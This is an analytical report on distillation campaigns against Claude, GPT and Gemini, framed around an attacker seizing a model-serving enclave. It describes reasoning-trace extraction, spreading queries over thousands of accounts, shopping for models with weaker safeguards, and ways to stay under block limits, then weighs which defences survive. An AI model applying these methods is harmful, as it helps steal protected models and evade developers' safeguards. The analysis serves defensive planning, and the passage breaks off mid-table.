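Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. An exchange is one prompt and its answer. The companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts because Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges. It targeted Claude's skill at coding and at agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task by itself using tools such as a web browser. Anthropic detected the campaign while MiniMax was still training its own model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A captor couldn't switch to a newer version, because it would have only the one that was running when it seized the building.

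Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million exchanges, which covered agentic work, coding, data analysis, computer vision and computer use. It later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Developers usually hide these traces or show only a summary.

DeepSeek had just over 150,000 exchanges with Claude, and used some of them to grade answers for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a high score, so the developer needs a way to score the attempts. DeepSeek gave Claude marking schemes to score them with. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship.

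Grading matters for a seized enclave because a grade can be only a few tokens long. A quota of 50 million output tokens allows 100,000 answers of 500 tokens, or five million grades of ten tokens if the model doesn't reason first. An owner who wants to limit grading would have to count prompt tokens too.

Anthropic says it identified all three companies with high confidence, using internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies in the industry. The metadata for Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's public product plans.

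### The larger campaigns of spring and summer

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives volumes for five of them. The table combines these volumes with the February figures.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers that would pass censorship |
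| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Training data made from its own users' sessions |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Reasoning traces, especially for software and long tasks |
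| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | Reasoning traces and answers to its customers' requests |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, cleaning and grading of training data |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces and answers to its customers' requests |

Alibaba's campaign was the largest that Anthropic had measured, with more than nine times as many exchanges as the three February campaigns combined. At its peak, it sent nearly three million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train three versions of its Qwen models. Alibaba also used Claude to help with its research on model design and to build reinforcement learning environments.

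Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. A customer who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model would get Claude's answer, and Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anyone distilling a model has to find enough realistic prompts, and relaying customers' requests provides them. A captor could get them the same way, by connecting the seized model to a public chatbot.

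Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, used Claude at several stages of training its models. Over ten days in June, it used 770,609 exchanges to have Claude clean up reasoning traces it had already taken from Claude. Claude also judged the outputs of other models, filtered training data and wrote new tasks with solutions. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu turned public records of software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises and collected solutions from another US company's model. It used Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to grade the results.

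Zhipu first tried to get this hacking skill from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic saw Zhipu's employees switch to Opus 4.6 and the other company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A captor would have the same choice at a site that runs an older model alongside the newest one, so an owner should retire old models as carefully as old serving code.

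The other two companies relied on resellers. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In the simpler enclave design, the host decrypts each prompt before forwarding it, so a dishonest host operator could collect answers in a similar way long before any seizure. If prompts stayed encrypted until they reached the enclave, the operator could keep only the answers to its own queries.

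### A few queries from each of many accounts

The campaigns relied on commercial proxy services, which resell access to foreign models through large pools of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation queries with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

The volume from each account could be small. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account in total. Moonshot relayed its 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts, which is fewer than six requests per account each day. Many office workers use a chatbot more than that, so a limit on each user would have had little effect. Anthropic detected the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of near-identical prompts.

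A captor needs no such disguise and could match these volumes on the seized hardware. At 500 tokens an answer, one enclave from the earlier examples produces 864,000 answers a day, so it would equal MiniMax's 13 million exchanges in about 15 days and Alibaba's 151 million in 175 days. A site with 100 such enclaves could equal Alibaba's total in 42 hours. Agentic exchanges may well be ten times as long, in which case the site would need two and a half weeks.

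A query quota would make a large difference at this scale. In the earlier quota example, the captor has 5 billion tokens left, enough for 10 million answers of 500 tokens (fewer than MiniMax collected) or one million answers of 5,000 tokens.

### The campaigns against GPT and Gemini

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, posted on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that targeted reasoning OpenAI hides from users. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July, then saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation.

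The operators found a way to make OpenAI's model reproduce its hidden reasoning as visible text. OpenAI encrypts that reasoning, and the operators never broke the encryption or got into the company's databases. Johnson reports that OpenAI has fixed the flaw, that outside researchers reported a similar one in August, and that OpenAI says other companies' models have it too.

OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of this activity to people working for Moonshot. Johnson points out that the post gives no technical evidence for the link, and OpenAI declined to share more, citing security. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment but reported no reply.

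The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the US government's most detailed accusation in a joint advisory, AA26-251A, on 8 September 2026. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

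The advisory is also the main public source on Gemini. It lists preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash among the models that DeepSeek distilled. It accuses Moonshot of using several Gemini 2.5 models, and MiniMax of using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model's coding and reasoning. It gives no separate count for Gemini.

The NSA, CISA and FBI describe well-organised operations in which the companies spread their requests over the developers' own services, cloud providers and services that offer many models, and switched automatically when one route stopped working. The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. They also tested the quality of the answers to find out whether a developer had tampered with them, which is the only one of these skills a captor would need.

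### What the developers did about it

Distillers especially want reasoning traces because these contain steps that the final answer leaves out. Anthropic found that a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Developers have therefore put much of their effort into protecting the traces.

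Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) claims that the company's defences cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the same result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The defences have three layers, as 许 explains in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

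The first layer controls access to the models' reasoning. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit earlier parts of a conversation, a method distillers had been using to extract protected reasoning. Older models can't read newer models' traces, and only the organisation that made a request to Sonnet 5.5 can reuse the resulting reasoning.

The second layer is a two-stage classifier that detects and blocks extraction attempts. Anthropic puts its false-alarm rate below 0.1%. The third layer penalizes repeated attempts. Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

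Anthropic calls the evidence for the 90 to 99% reduction early. The estimate presumably leaves out any campaign that escaped Anthropic's detectors. It also measures how much distillers collect from Claude, not how well their models turn out. A distiller that finds Claude too difficult can switch to another company's model, as Zhipu did.

The defenses against distillation also burden legitimate users. According to 许, some developers must change their software to work with the new restriction on editing conversations. The classifier blocks a small share of honest requests, and customers pay for those too. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. If that count includes prompts, the answers were a smaller amount, but it still suggests that distillers want far more than the billions of tokens in the government's advisory.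 A hundred of the example enclaves would need 23 days to generate a trillion tokens.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, posted on 20 November, describes a similar mix of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. The company tested its defences with automated attackers that adapt their methods. Attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI was also acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week.

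O'Shei (2026) objects in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them. When a model works alone on a long task, its reasoning often shows the first sign that something is going wrong. If the user can't read that reasoning, the model may do damage before anyone stops it. The same objection applies to an enclave, perhaps more strongly, because the model owner can't see the traffic either.

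### Which defences would survive a seizure

The developers' defences depend on different kinds of control, and a model owner would lose most of them along with the building.

| What the defence needs | Examples | In a seized enclave |
|---|---|---|
| A view of traffic across accounts | Linking accounts by payment, address or timing; sharing warnings between companies | Lost, because the captor sends all the queries and reports none |
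| Power to refuse a customer | Bans, identity checks, tighter limits, charges for blocked requests | Lost, apart from any licence check or quota in the serving code |
| Regular updates | Classifiers that recognise new extraction methods | Keeps working, but stays as it was on the day of the seizure |
| Only code or weights that ship with the model | Hidden or summarised reasoning, reasoning tied to one conversation, trained refusals | Keeps working |

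The first two rows contain the measures that exposed the campaigns. An enclave could be programmed to check its own queries for patterns, but it has no payment records or trustworthy IP addresses to compare. The agencies also advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. The serving code could do this without the owner's help, but it can't distinguish a captor from a customer, so it would have to alter answers based on the queries alone or degrade them for everyone.

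The owner could send a classifier's weights encrypted, along with the model's, so that the captor couldn't study them on another machine. But the owner couldn't update the classifier after the seizure, and OpenAI's figures suggest how much updates help. If someone had seized an enclave running GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, the success rate would have stayed at 54%. Part of the later improvement came from training the model itself, which the owner of a seized enclave can't change either.

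A very low success rate is less reassuring when the attacker can keep trying. Anthropic describes one company that sent Claude over twelve thousand test requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the company then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. At 500 tokens an answer, the example hardware could run the same experiment in 20 minutes. Anthropic can block a technique after noticing it, but it can't do this in a seized enclave, so a technique that works there once will keep working.

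The serving code could count blocked requests and stop answering after too many. The limit would have to allow for false alarms, which at a rate of 0.1% could reach 864 a day on a busy enclave. With a limit of 2,000 blocked requests a day, a captor with one enclave would need about six days to run the 12,000 tests. A captor with 100 enclaves could send 120 tests to each and stay well under the limit.

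Controls on the reasoning itself hold up best after a seizure. According to O'Shei, OpenAI's service drops the protected reasoning that follows any message a user edits. A commercial service has to enforce such a rule across many servers and accounts, whereas an enclave's serving code could keep each reasoning trace in protected memory with its conversation and never release it, even encrypted. It could also delete every trace once the answer was complete. The captor would then have no traces to carry from one conversation to another, but the model would be slower for honest customers in long conversations because it would have to repeat some of its reasoning.

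The captor can still ask the model to explain its answers. Customers often want explanations, and DeepSeek did not need access to the hidden trace to request reconstructed reasoning in the February campaign. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a defence probably fails if it leaks enough information to rebuild approximate traces.

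Safeguards can also make a model less helpful without the user being told. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of such safeguards in Fable 5. They make the model less useful for developing competing models by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. If the model's owner included them in the enclave, a captor would find it harder to use the model as an AI engineer, as Alibaba did, and might not notice which answers were worse. They would be less effective against a captor who only asked ordinary questions and trained a student model on the replies.

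### The dispute over what the companies gained

The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' AI development. That scale and sophistication are good evidence that the companies valued the answers highly, but weak evidence of how much the answers improved their models.

The advisory also wrongly lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. They came out in August and September 2025, so neither can have contributed to the original R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in early 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. These errors and oddities are a reason for caution about the claims linking particular models, but they don't show that the campaigns never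 happened, and Anthropic's account supports many of the same accusations.

Anthropic's position is close to the agencies'. In February it said that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In September it added that its own experiments had produced large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Anthropic knows more about the traffic than any outsider, but it competes with the accused companies and cites the campaigns to argue for chip export controls that would hold those companies back.

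The White House made a more limited claim in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports on a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost but lack the originals' full performance. The two positions are compatible if distillation brings a company close to the frontier on the skills it targets and leaves it behind elsewhere. Such a copy would still be valuable to a captor that only wanted a model that was good at programming, for example.

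China rejects the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" and urged the US to stop making unfounded accusations (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). An article from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique, and the disagreement over it as a technical dispute that American companies and officials have made political. The agencies and Anthropic agree that distillation is a normal method when the teacher's owner permits it. They object to the fraud, the scale and the lack of permission, none of which affects how well the method works.

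Independent writers have mostly found reports of the campaigns credible. An article in Just Security, a US law and policy journal, treats OpenAI's evidence to a congressional committee as support for Anthropic's account of DeepSeek. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* also cites OpenAI's claim that the attackers were trying to recreate the entire process of training a model. Both rely heavily on the developers' own evidence, which concerns what the companies collected. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats how much distillation improves performance as the core question and notes that some prominent early research on reasoning also built on Gemini.

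The volumes suggest that the exchanges' value for training differed between companies. Even at 5,000 tokens an exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report come to 750 million tokens, about 0.005% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek says it used to train its V3 model. That is too little to replace a model's basic training, but it could help considerably in the later stages, where developers use much smaller sets of examples and grades to teach a model to reason. At the same length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to 755 billion tokens, enough to be a substantial part of a training set.

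The new defences may help test whether the agencies are right about the importance of extraction. If they are right, and the defences have really cut extraction by 90% or more, the accused companies' next models should fall further behind. The effect might take many months to appear, because the companies can keep training on the data they already have, buy old transcripts or turn to less protected models. Other causes, such as a shortage of chips, could also slow them down.

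A captor's gain would also depend on what it already had. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the others had capable models, experienced researchers and enough chips to train on the answers they collected. An armed group that seized a data centre might collect just as many answers and be unable to do much with them. A government could pass the answers to a good domestic AI company, which would already know what to ask the model for.

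## Distillation scaling laws: what more teacher output buys

A captor with no quota could collect more answers than any of these companies did, but the extra answers are useful only if they keep improving the student. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) measures this for one kind of distillation and gives a scaling law for it. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how good a model will be from its size and the amount of training.

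### The experiments and the formula

The teachers and students had between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, and trained on a few billion to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The teacher processed existing text rather than generating its own, and at each position it gave a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The student learned to match those probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues fitted the law to 697 student runs, and its predictions were within about 1% of the results.

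Both models were measured by their loss on real text, where lower is better. The loss at each position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the overall loss is the average across positions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 13.5% would have a loss of 2.0.

With the fitted constants filled in, the law is:

*L* = *T* + *C* × *K*

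*K* = (2,243 / *N*^0.321 + 24,181 / *D*^0.637)^0.764

*C* = *T*^(−2.549) × (1 + (*T* / (1.315 × *U*))^11.11)^(−47.03)

*U* = 1.220 + (3,355 / *N*^0.408 + 18,186 / *D*^0.431)^0.452

*L* is the student's loss and *T* is the teacher's. *N* is the number of weights in the student, excluding those that only convert tokens into vectors, and *D* is the number of distillation tokens. *K* measures how much the student's size and data limit its imitation of the teacher. *U* is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on *D* tokens of text. Of that loss, 1.220 is the part no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. *C* adjusts for the teacher's strength relative to the student's. The teacher's size and training affect the student only through *T*.

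### A student with a billion weights

Suppose the student has a billion weights and the teacher's loss is 2.0, about what the formula for *U* gives for the study's 7.75-billion-weight teacher. With 20 billion distillation tokens, *U* is 2.375, *K* is 2.257 and *C* is 0.123. The student's loss is then 2.0 + 0.123 × 2.257, or about 2.277. The same calculation for larger amounts of data gives:

| Tokens | Loss after distillation | Loss after ordinary training |
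|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.277 | 2.375 |
| 100 billion | 2.204 | 2.240 |
| 500 billion | 2.152 | 2.163 |
| Unlimited | 2.091 | 2.079 |

Going from 20 billion to 100 billion tokens lowers the distilled student's loss by 0.072. The next 400 billion lower it by only 0.052, so each of those tokens reduces the loss about a seventh as much on average. Even with unlimited tokens, far outside the range tested, the student's loss would be 2.091. A student with 10 billion weights would reach a lower loss, 2.030, after 100 billion tokens.

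### When distillation beats ordinary training

Distillation's advantage over ordinary training shrinks as the data grows, and for this student it disappears at about 2.5 trillion tokens. The teacher's probabilities are more informative than a single next word, so they help most when training is short. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always catches up with enough data or computing power, though this takes longer for larger students.

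Busbridge and colleagues recommend ordinary training over distillation if a developer would have to train a teacher and use it for only one student. A captor gets a teacher that someone else has paid to train, which is the most favourable case for distillation. Even so, a captor that already has trillions of tokens of ordinary text would gain little from using the enclave to pretrain a small student.

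### Why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student

In some of the experiments, improving the teacher eventually made the student worse. This is called the capacity gap. The law shows it for the same billion-weight student with 100 billion tokens:

| Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2.250 |
| 2.0 | 2.204 |
| 1.8 | 2.214 |
| 1.6 | 2.245 |

The last two rows are extrapolations, because even the largest model in the study, trained on the most data, would have a loss of about 1.9. A frontier model would be further outside the tested range.

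As the teachers improved, the students matched the teachers' probabilities less closely. Busbridge and colleagues explain this gap with a simple mathematical model in which teacher and student build their answers from basic patterns. The teacher can use more patterns than the student, but must divide a fixed budget among them. A stronger teacher spreads this budget over more patterns and gives each one less weight. The student can copy only the first few, at their reduced weight, so it ends up further from the truth than it would with a weaker teacher.

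The gap between teacher and student depends on how well each model learns as well as on its size, so training the student longer narrows it. A captor could also use a larger student, or first distil the seized model into one of intermediate size and use that as the teacher, an approach that earlier researchers proposed.

A larger teacher can also produce a worse student when the student learns reasoning from text. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers with many students. Teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion weights often produced worse students than QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion. DeepSeek-R1 was a poor match for a student with 3 billion weights, and students also learned less from teachers in unfamiliar model families. A captor would therefore have to test whether its student could learn from the seized model's style of reasoning,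 and might need another model to rewrite the answers before training the student on them.

### Learning from text alone

The scaling law assumes that the teacher reveals the probability of every possible next token. An enclave that returns only text withholds this, and the captor has to train with a different loss. The two losses at one position are:

With log-probabilities: loss = −Σ *p*(*a*) × log *q*(*a*)

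With text: loss = −log *q*(*y*)

Here *p*(*a*) is the teacher's probability for token *a*, *q*(*a*) is the student's, and Σ sums over the whole vocabulary. In the second formula, *y* is the token the teacher generated.

Suppose the teacher gives "doctor" 60%, "physician" 30% and "nurse" 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 25% and 25%. If the student trains on the teacher's log-probabilities, the loss is 0.970, and training moves all three probabilities towards the teacher's at once. If the student sees only that the teacher wrote "doctor", the loss is 0.693, and training makes "doctor" more likely. The student doesn't learn that "physician" was a good alternative or that "nurse" was a poor one.

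Over many samples, the text loss averages out to the same 0.970, provided the teacher picks its words according to its own probabilities. A captor with unlimited queries could therefore recover some of the missing information by repeated sampling. Doing this partway through an answer is easiest if the interface lets users write the beginning of the model's answer. Anthropic has removed this feature, called prefill, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

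Busbridge and colleagues also tested students that saw only part of the teacher's output. Training on only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens raised the student's loss by 0.11, almost as much as the billion-weight student's loss falls when its training data grows from 20 billion to 500 billion tokens. But when the student also learned from the real next word in the text, the difference shrank to 0.01 or less. A captor has plenty of real text, so an enclave that returned the top 128 log-probabilities would protect the model little better than one that returned them all.

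Students trained only on the teacher's most likely token became overconfident, and more training made this worse. An enclave that always returned its most likely token would have the same effect, though an overconfident student can still be good at mathematics or programming.

Text has other weaknesses as a training signal. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) lists three: the collected answers cover only some of what the teacher might have written, they may not suit what the student can learn, and the student is trained on the teacher's text but later has to continue from its own, including its mistakes. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that students trained on text are also more likely to memorise difficult examples.

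Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to apply to text-only distillation but say they can't be sure. The web text they used was also poorly suited to testing reasoning, which is much of what makes a frontier model worth copying.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed how much reasoning a student model can learn from text. DeepSeek assembled 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens each, for a total of 4.3 billion tokens. About 600,000 of the samples were reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, and the rest covered subjects such as writing, translation and factual questions. For each reasoning problem, an intermediate version of R1 wrote several answers, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones.

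DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open models on this text for two or three passes, without reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of problems each student solved on the first attempt in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Student from Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 16.9 |
| Student from Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 37.6 |
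| Student from Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 39.6 |
| Student from Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 53.1 |
| Student from Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 57.2 |
| Student from Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 65.9 |

All six students learned from the same samples, so the differences between them come from the models DeepSeek started with. The largest Qwen student came within about nine points of a teacher with about 20 times as many weights. It also matched or beat the Llama student on mathematics, despite having less than half as many weights, which suggests that a student's earlier training matters as well as its size. These tests are easy for the best models of late 2026, and a student could fall much further behind its teacher on harder work.

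Creating the data took DeepSeek only about 5,000 GPU-hours, which it values at $10,000. A captor with 5 billion tokens left, as in the earlier quota example, could produce a dataset of the same size but would have few tokens to spare for wrong answers.

However, DeepSeek owned its teacher and could record all of its reasoning. A captor might get only final answers or summaries, which taught Anthropic's test student less than full traces did. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) studies how to make up some of the difference by asking the same teacher several targeted questions about each solution. Breaking a solution into steps helped, but breaking the steps down further brought diminishing returns. Some solutions with wrong final answers were still useful because their intermediate reasoning was sound.

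### How quickly the gains run out

A much smaller set of answers can make a large difference. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 920 old AIME problems, each with one unfiltered solution from R1. The student consistently beat models trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of problems. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 averaged 8,793 reasoning tokens on competition problems, so 920 solutions would take about 8 million tokens. One of the example enclaves could generate them in about 27 minutes. The student had presumably learned most of the mathematics already, and the solutions taught it to reason at greater length.

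Each additional sample usually improves the student less as the training set grows. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) increased its training set from 16,500 mathematical examples to 88,900. A student based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 improved from 71.8% to 79.7% across five tests, but the last two increases in data added only 0.3 and 0.4 points. DeepSeek-Math-7B started higher, at 77.9%, and reached 80.6%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

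The point at which more teacher output stops helping depends on the task. In *Autonomous Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Graph-Based Fraud Detection* (2026), the student alone stopped improving after about 100 samples of the teacher's reasoning. More samples helped only when it then trained together with a second network that analysed links between users. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), the student's chemistry score rose from 19.3 to 32.5 as the number of filtered samples increased from 50,000 to 360,000, with no sign of levelling off. A quota that limited a captor to a few million tokens might therefore protect a broad scientific skill but hardly protect a narrow one.

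Asking the same questions again is less useful than asking new ones. A student with half a billion weights scored 45.1% when Javaheri and colleagues trained it on one answer per question, 46.4% with three answers, and 46.0% with eight. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) argues that researchers should study adding answers and adding questions separately, because earlier work on scaling laws for synthetic data mostly added questions.

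More data can also hurt a very small student. *AgentArk* (2026) had groups of AI agents work on problems together and trained a single model on the results. A student with 0.6 billion weights gained from moderate amounts of data, but larger amounts often brought no improvement or made it worse.

### Agent skills

To teach a student to work as an agent, a developer collects trajectories, which record everything the agent read, wrote and did during a task. Researchers use far fewer trajectories than the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used, but each one is long. *SWE-Next* (2026) used 3,700 trajectories from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini to train students to repair software. *SWE-Prime* (2026) started with 32,161 successful trajectories and reports better performance from training on only selected segments of a smaller subset. At that study's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, the full set would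 come to at most 4.2 billion tokens, including the code and test results that the agent read but didn't write.

Careful selection can also matter more than volume. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) trained students with 14 billion and 32 billion weights on larger models' software-repair trajectories, using extra computing time to curate them. When the researchers instead used that time to generate four times as many teacher attempts, the resulting students still performed worse. A captor that recorded everything the model wrote could therefore do worse than one that collected less and checked it.

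To check the agent's changes to software, the captor has to set up each program with its tests and run the changed code. Besides the model, this takes ordinary computers and a lot of preparation. The seized model can write much of the set-up code, but this doesn't make slow tests run faster.

### Scoring the student's own attempts

In on-policy distillation, the student generates text and the teacher scores it, so the student trains on the kind of text it will later have to continue. In *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026), the student continues a passage for up to 512 tokens, and the teacher gives log-probabilities for 16 candidate tokens at each position. Training rewards the student for favouring tokens to which the teacher assigns higher probability. The student must keep generating new text as it improves, and *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) gives this as a reason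 for avoiding the method.

The student's starting ability limits the results. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) gave students 32 or 48 attempts at each mathematics problem before this kind of training. After training, they solved more problems on a single attempt, but on every test they still solved a smaller share than they had with 32 or 48 attempts before it. The training mostly made students more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally, and problems a student had never solved before accounted for at most an eighth of the improvement.

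The captor can't use this exact method on a text-only enclave, because it can't get a score for every token. It could still ask the seized model to grade each attempt or point out the first mistake. A grade is a single number for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long, so it gives the student much less guidance than per-token scores would.

The captor may be able to turn written feedback into a score for each token. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods in which a copy of the student acts as the teacher. The copy receives extra information, such as a worked solution or comments on the student's attempt, and uses it to score every token of that attempt. The student then learns to give similar probabilities without the extra information. The seized model could supply the solutions and comments as text, and the captor would get the log-probabilities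 from its own student. The student's ability to interpret and use the feedback would limit how well this works.

### What unlimited queries change

A quota of a few billion tokens is a much better defence against copying a model's general knowledge than against copying its skills. The scaling law applies to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, while DeepSeek's six students needed only 4.3 billion and the 920-problem student perhaps 8 million. Without a quota, a captor could copy many skills at this scale, and could keep collecting output on subjects like chemistry where more of it still improves the student.

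Unlimited queries also let the captor experiment with its prompts. Libon and colleagues distinguish an attacker's query budget from its data budget, the number of different prompts it has. A seizure removes the cost of queries, but good prompts remain scarce. The captor can ask the seized model to write new ones, train a student model on a sample of the answers, and then ask for more problems of the kinds the student gets wrong.

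Repeated sampling is useful for hard problems that the teacher sometimes fails. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt, but 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. A captor that can check the answers could keep only the correct ones and train its student on better work than the teacher usually produces. It can often check answers in mathematics and programming automatically. For an essay or a research plan, it would probably have to rely on the seized model's own grades, and the student would learn to produce whatever that model grades highly, including work it grades highly by mistake.

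None of this gives the captor a better student to start with. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on more than a thousand times as many tokens as it used to distill each of its six students, even counting three passes through the data. The captor can avoid pretraining by starting from one of the best open-weight models, which are only some months behind the frontier, but it then has to accept that model's size and earlier training.

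The captor also needs chips for training. A common approximation is that training takes six calculations per weight per token. Three passes through DeepSeek's data with a 32-billion-weight student would take about 2.5 × 10²¹ calculations. If each chip performs 500 trillion useful calculations a second, 64 chips could finish in less than a day. Distilling 500 billion tokens into a student that uses a trillion weights for every token would take 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which a thousand of these chips could finish in 69 days. The seized chips can't train the student while they are serving the model, and if the captor shuts down an enclave to free its chips, it may be unable to restart that enclave.

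## The Oxford experiments: distillation defences tested after further training

A captor with enough chips can keep training its student model after the student has learned from the seized model's answers. The usual next step is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This step matters for defences built into a model's outputs, which would survive a seizure. Researchers normally test such a defence by training a student model on the protected answers and measuring the student's performance straight away. Javaheri and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, put their student models through reinforcement learning before measuring them and found that some of the protection disappeared.

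### Distillation, reinforcement learning, or both

The Oxford team began by asking what a capable attacker would do. It trained eight base models, which had been pretrained but not yet trained in reasoning, on mathematics questions. Each model was trained separately by distillation, in which it imitated a teacher model's worked solutions, and by reinforcement learning on the same questions. The teacher was usually a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The team also trained the five smallest base models with distillation followed by reinforcement learning. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on three tests: GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and the harder Minerva Math and MATH500.

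| Student | Before training | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
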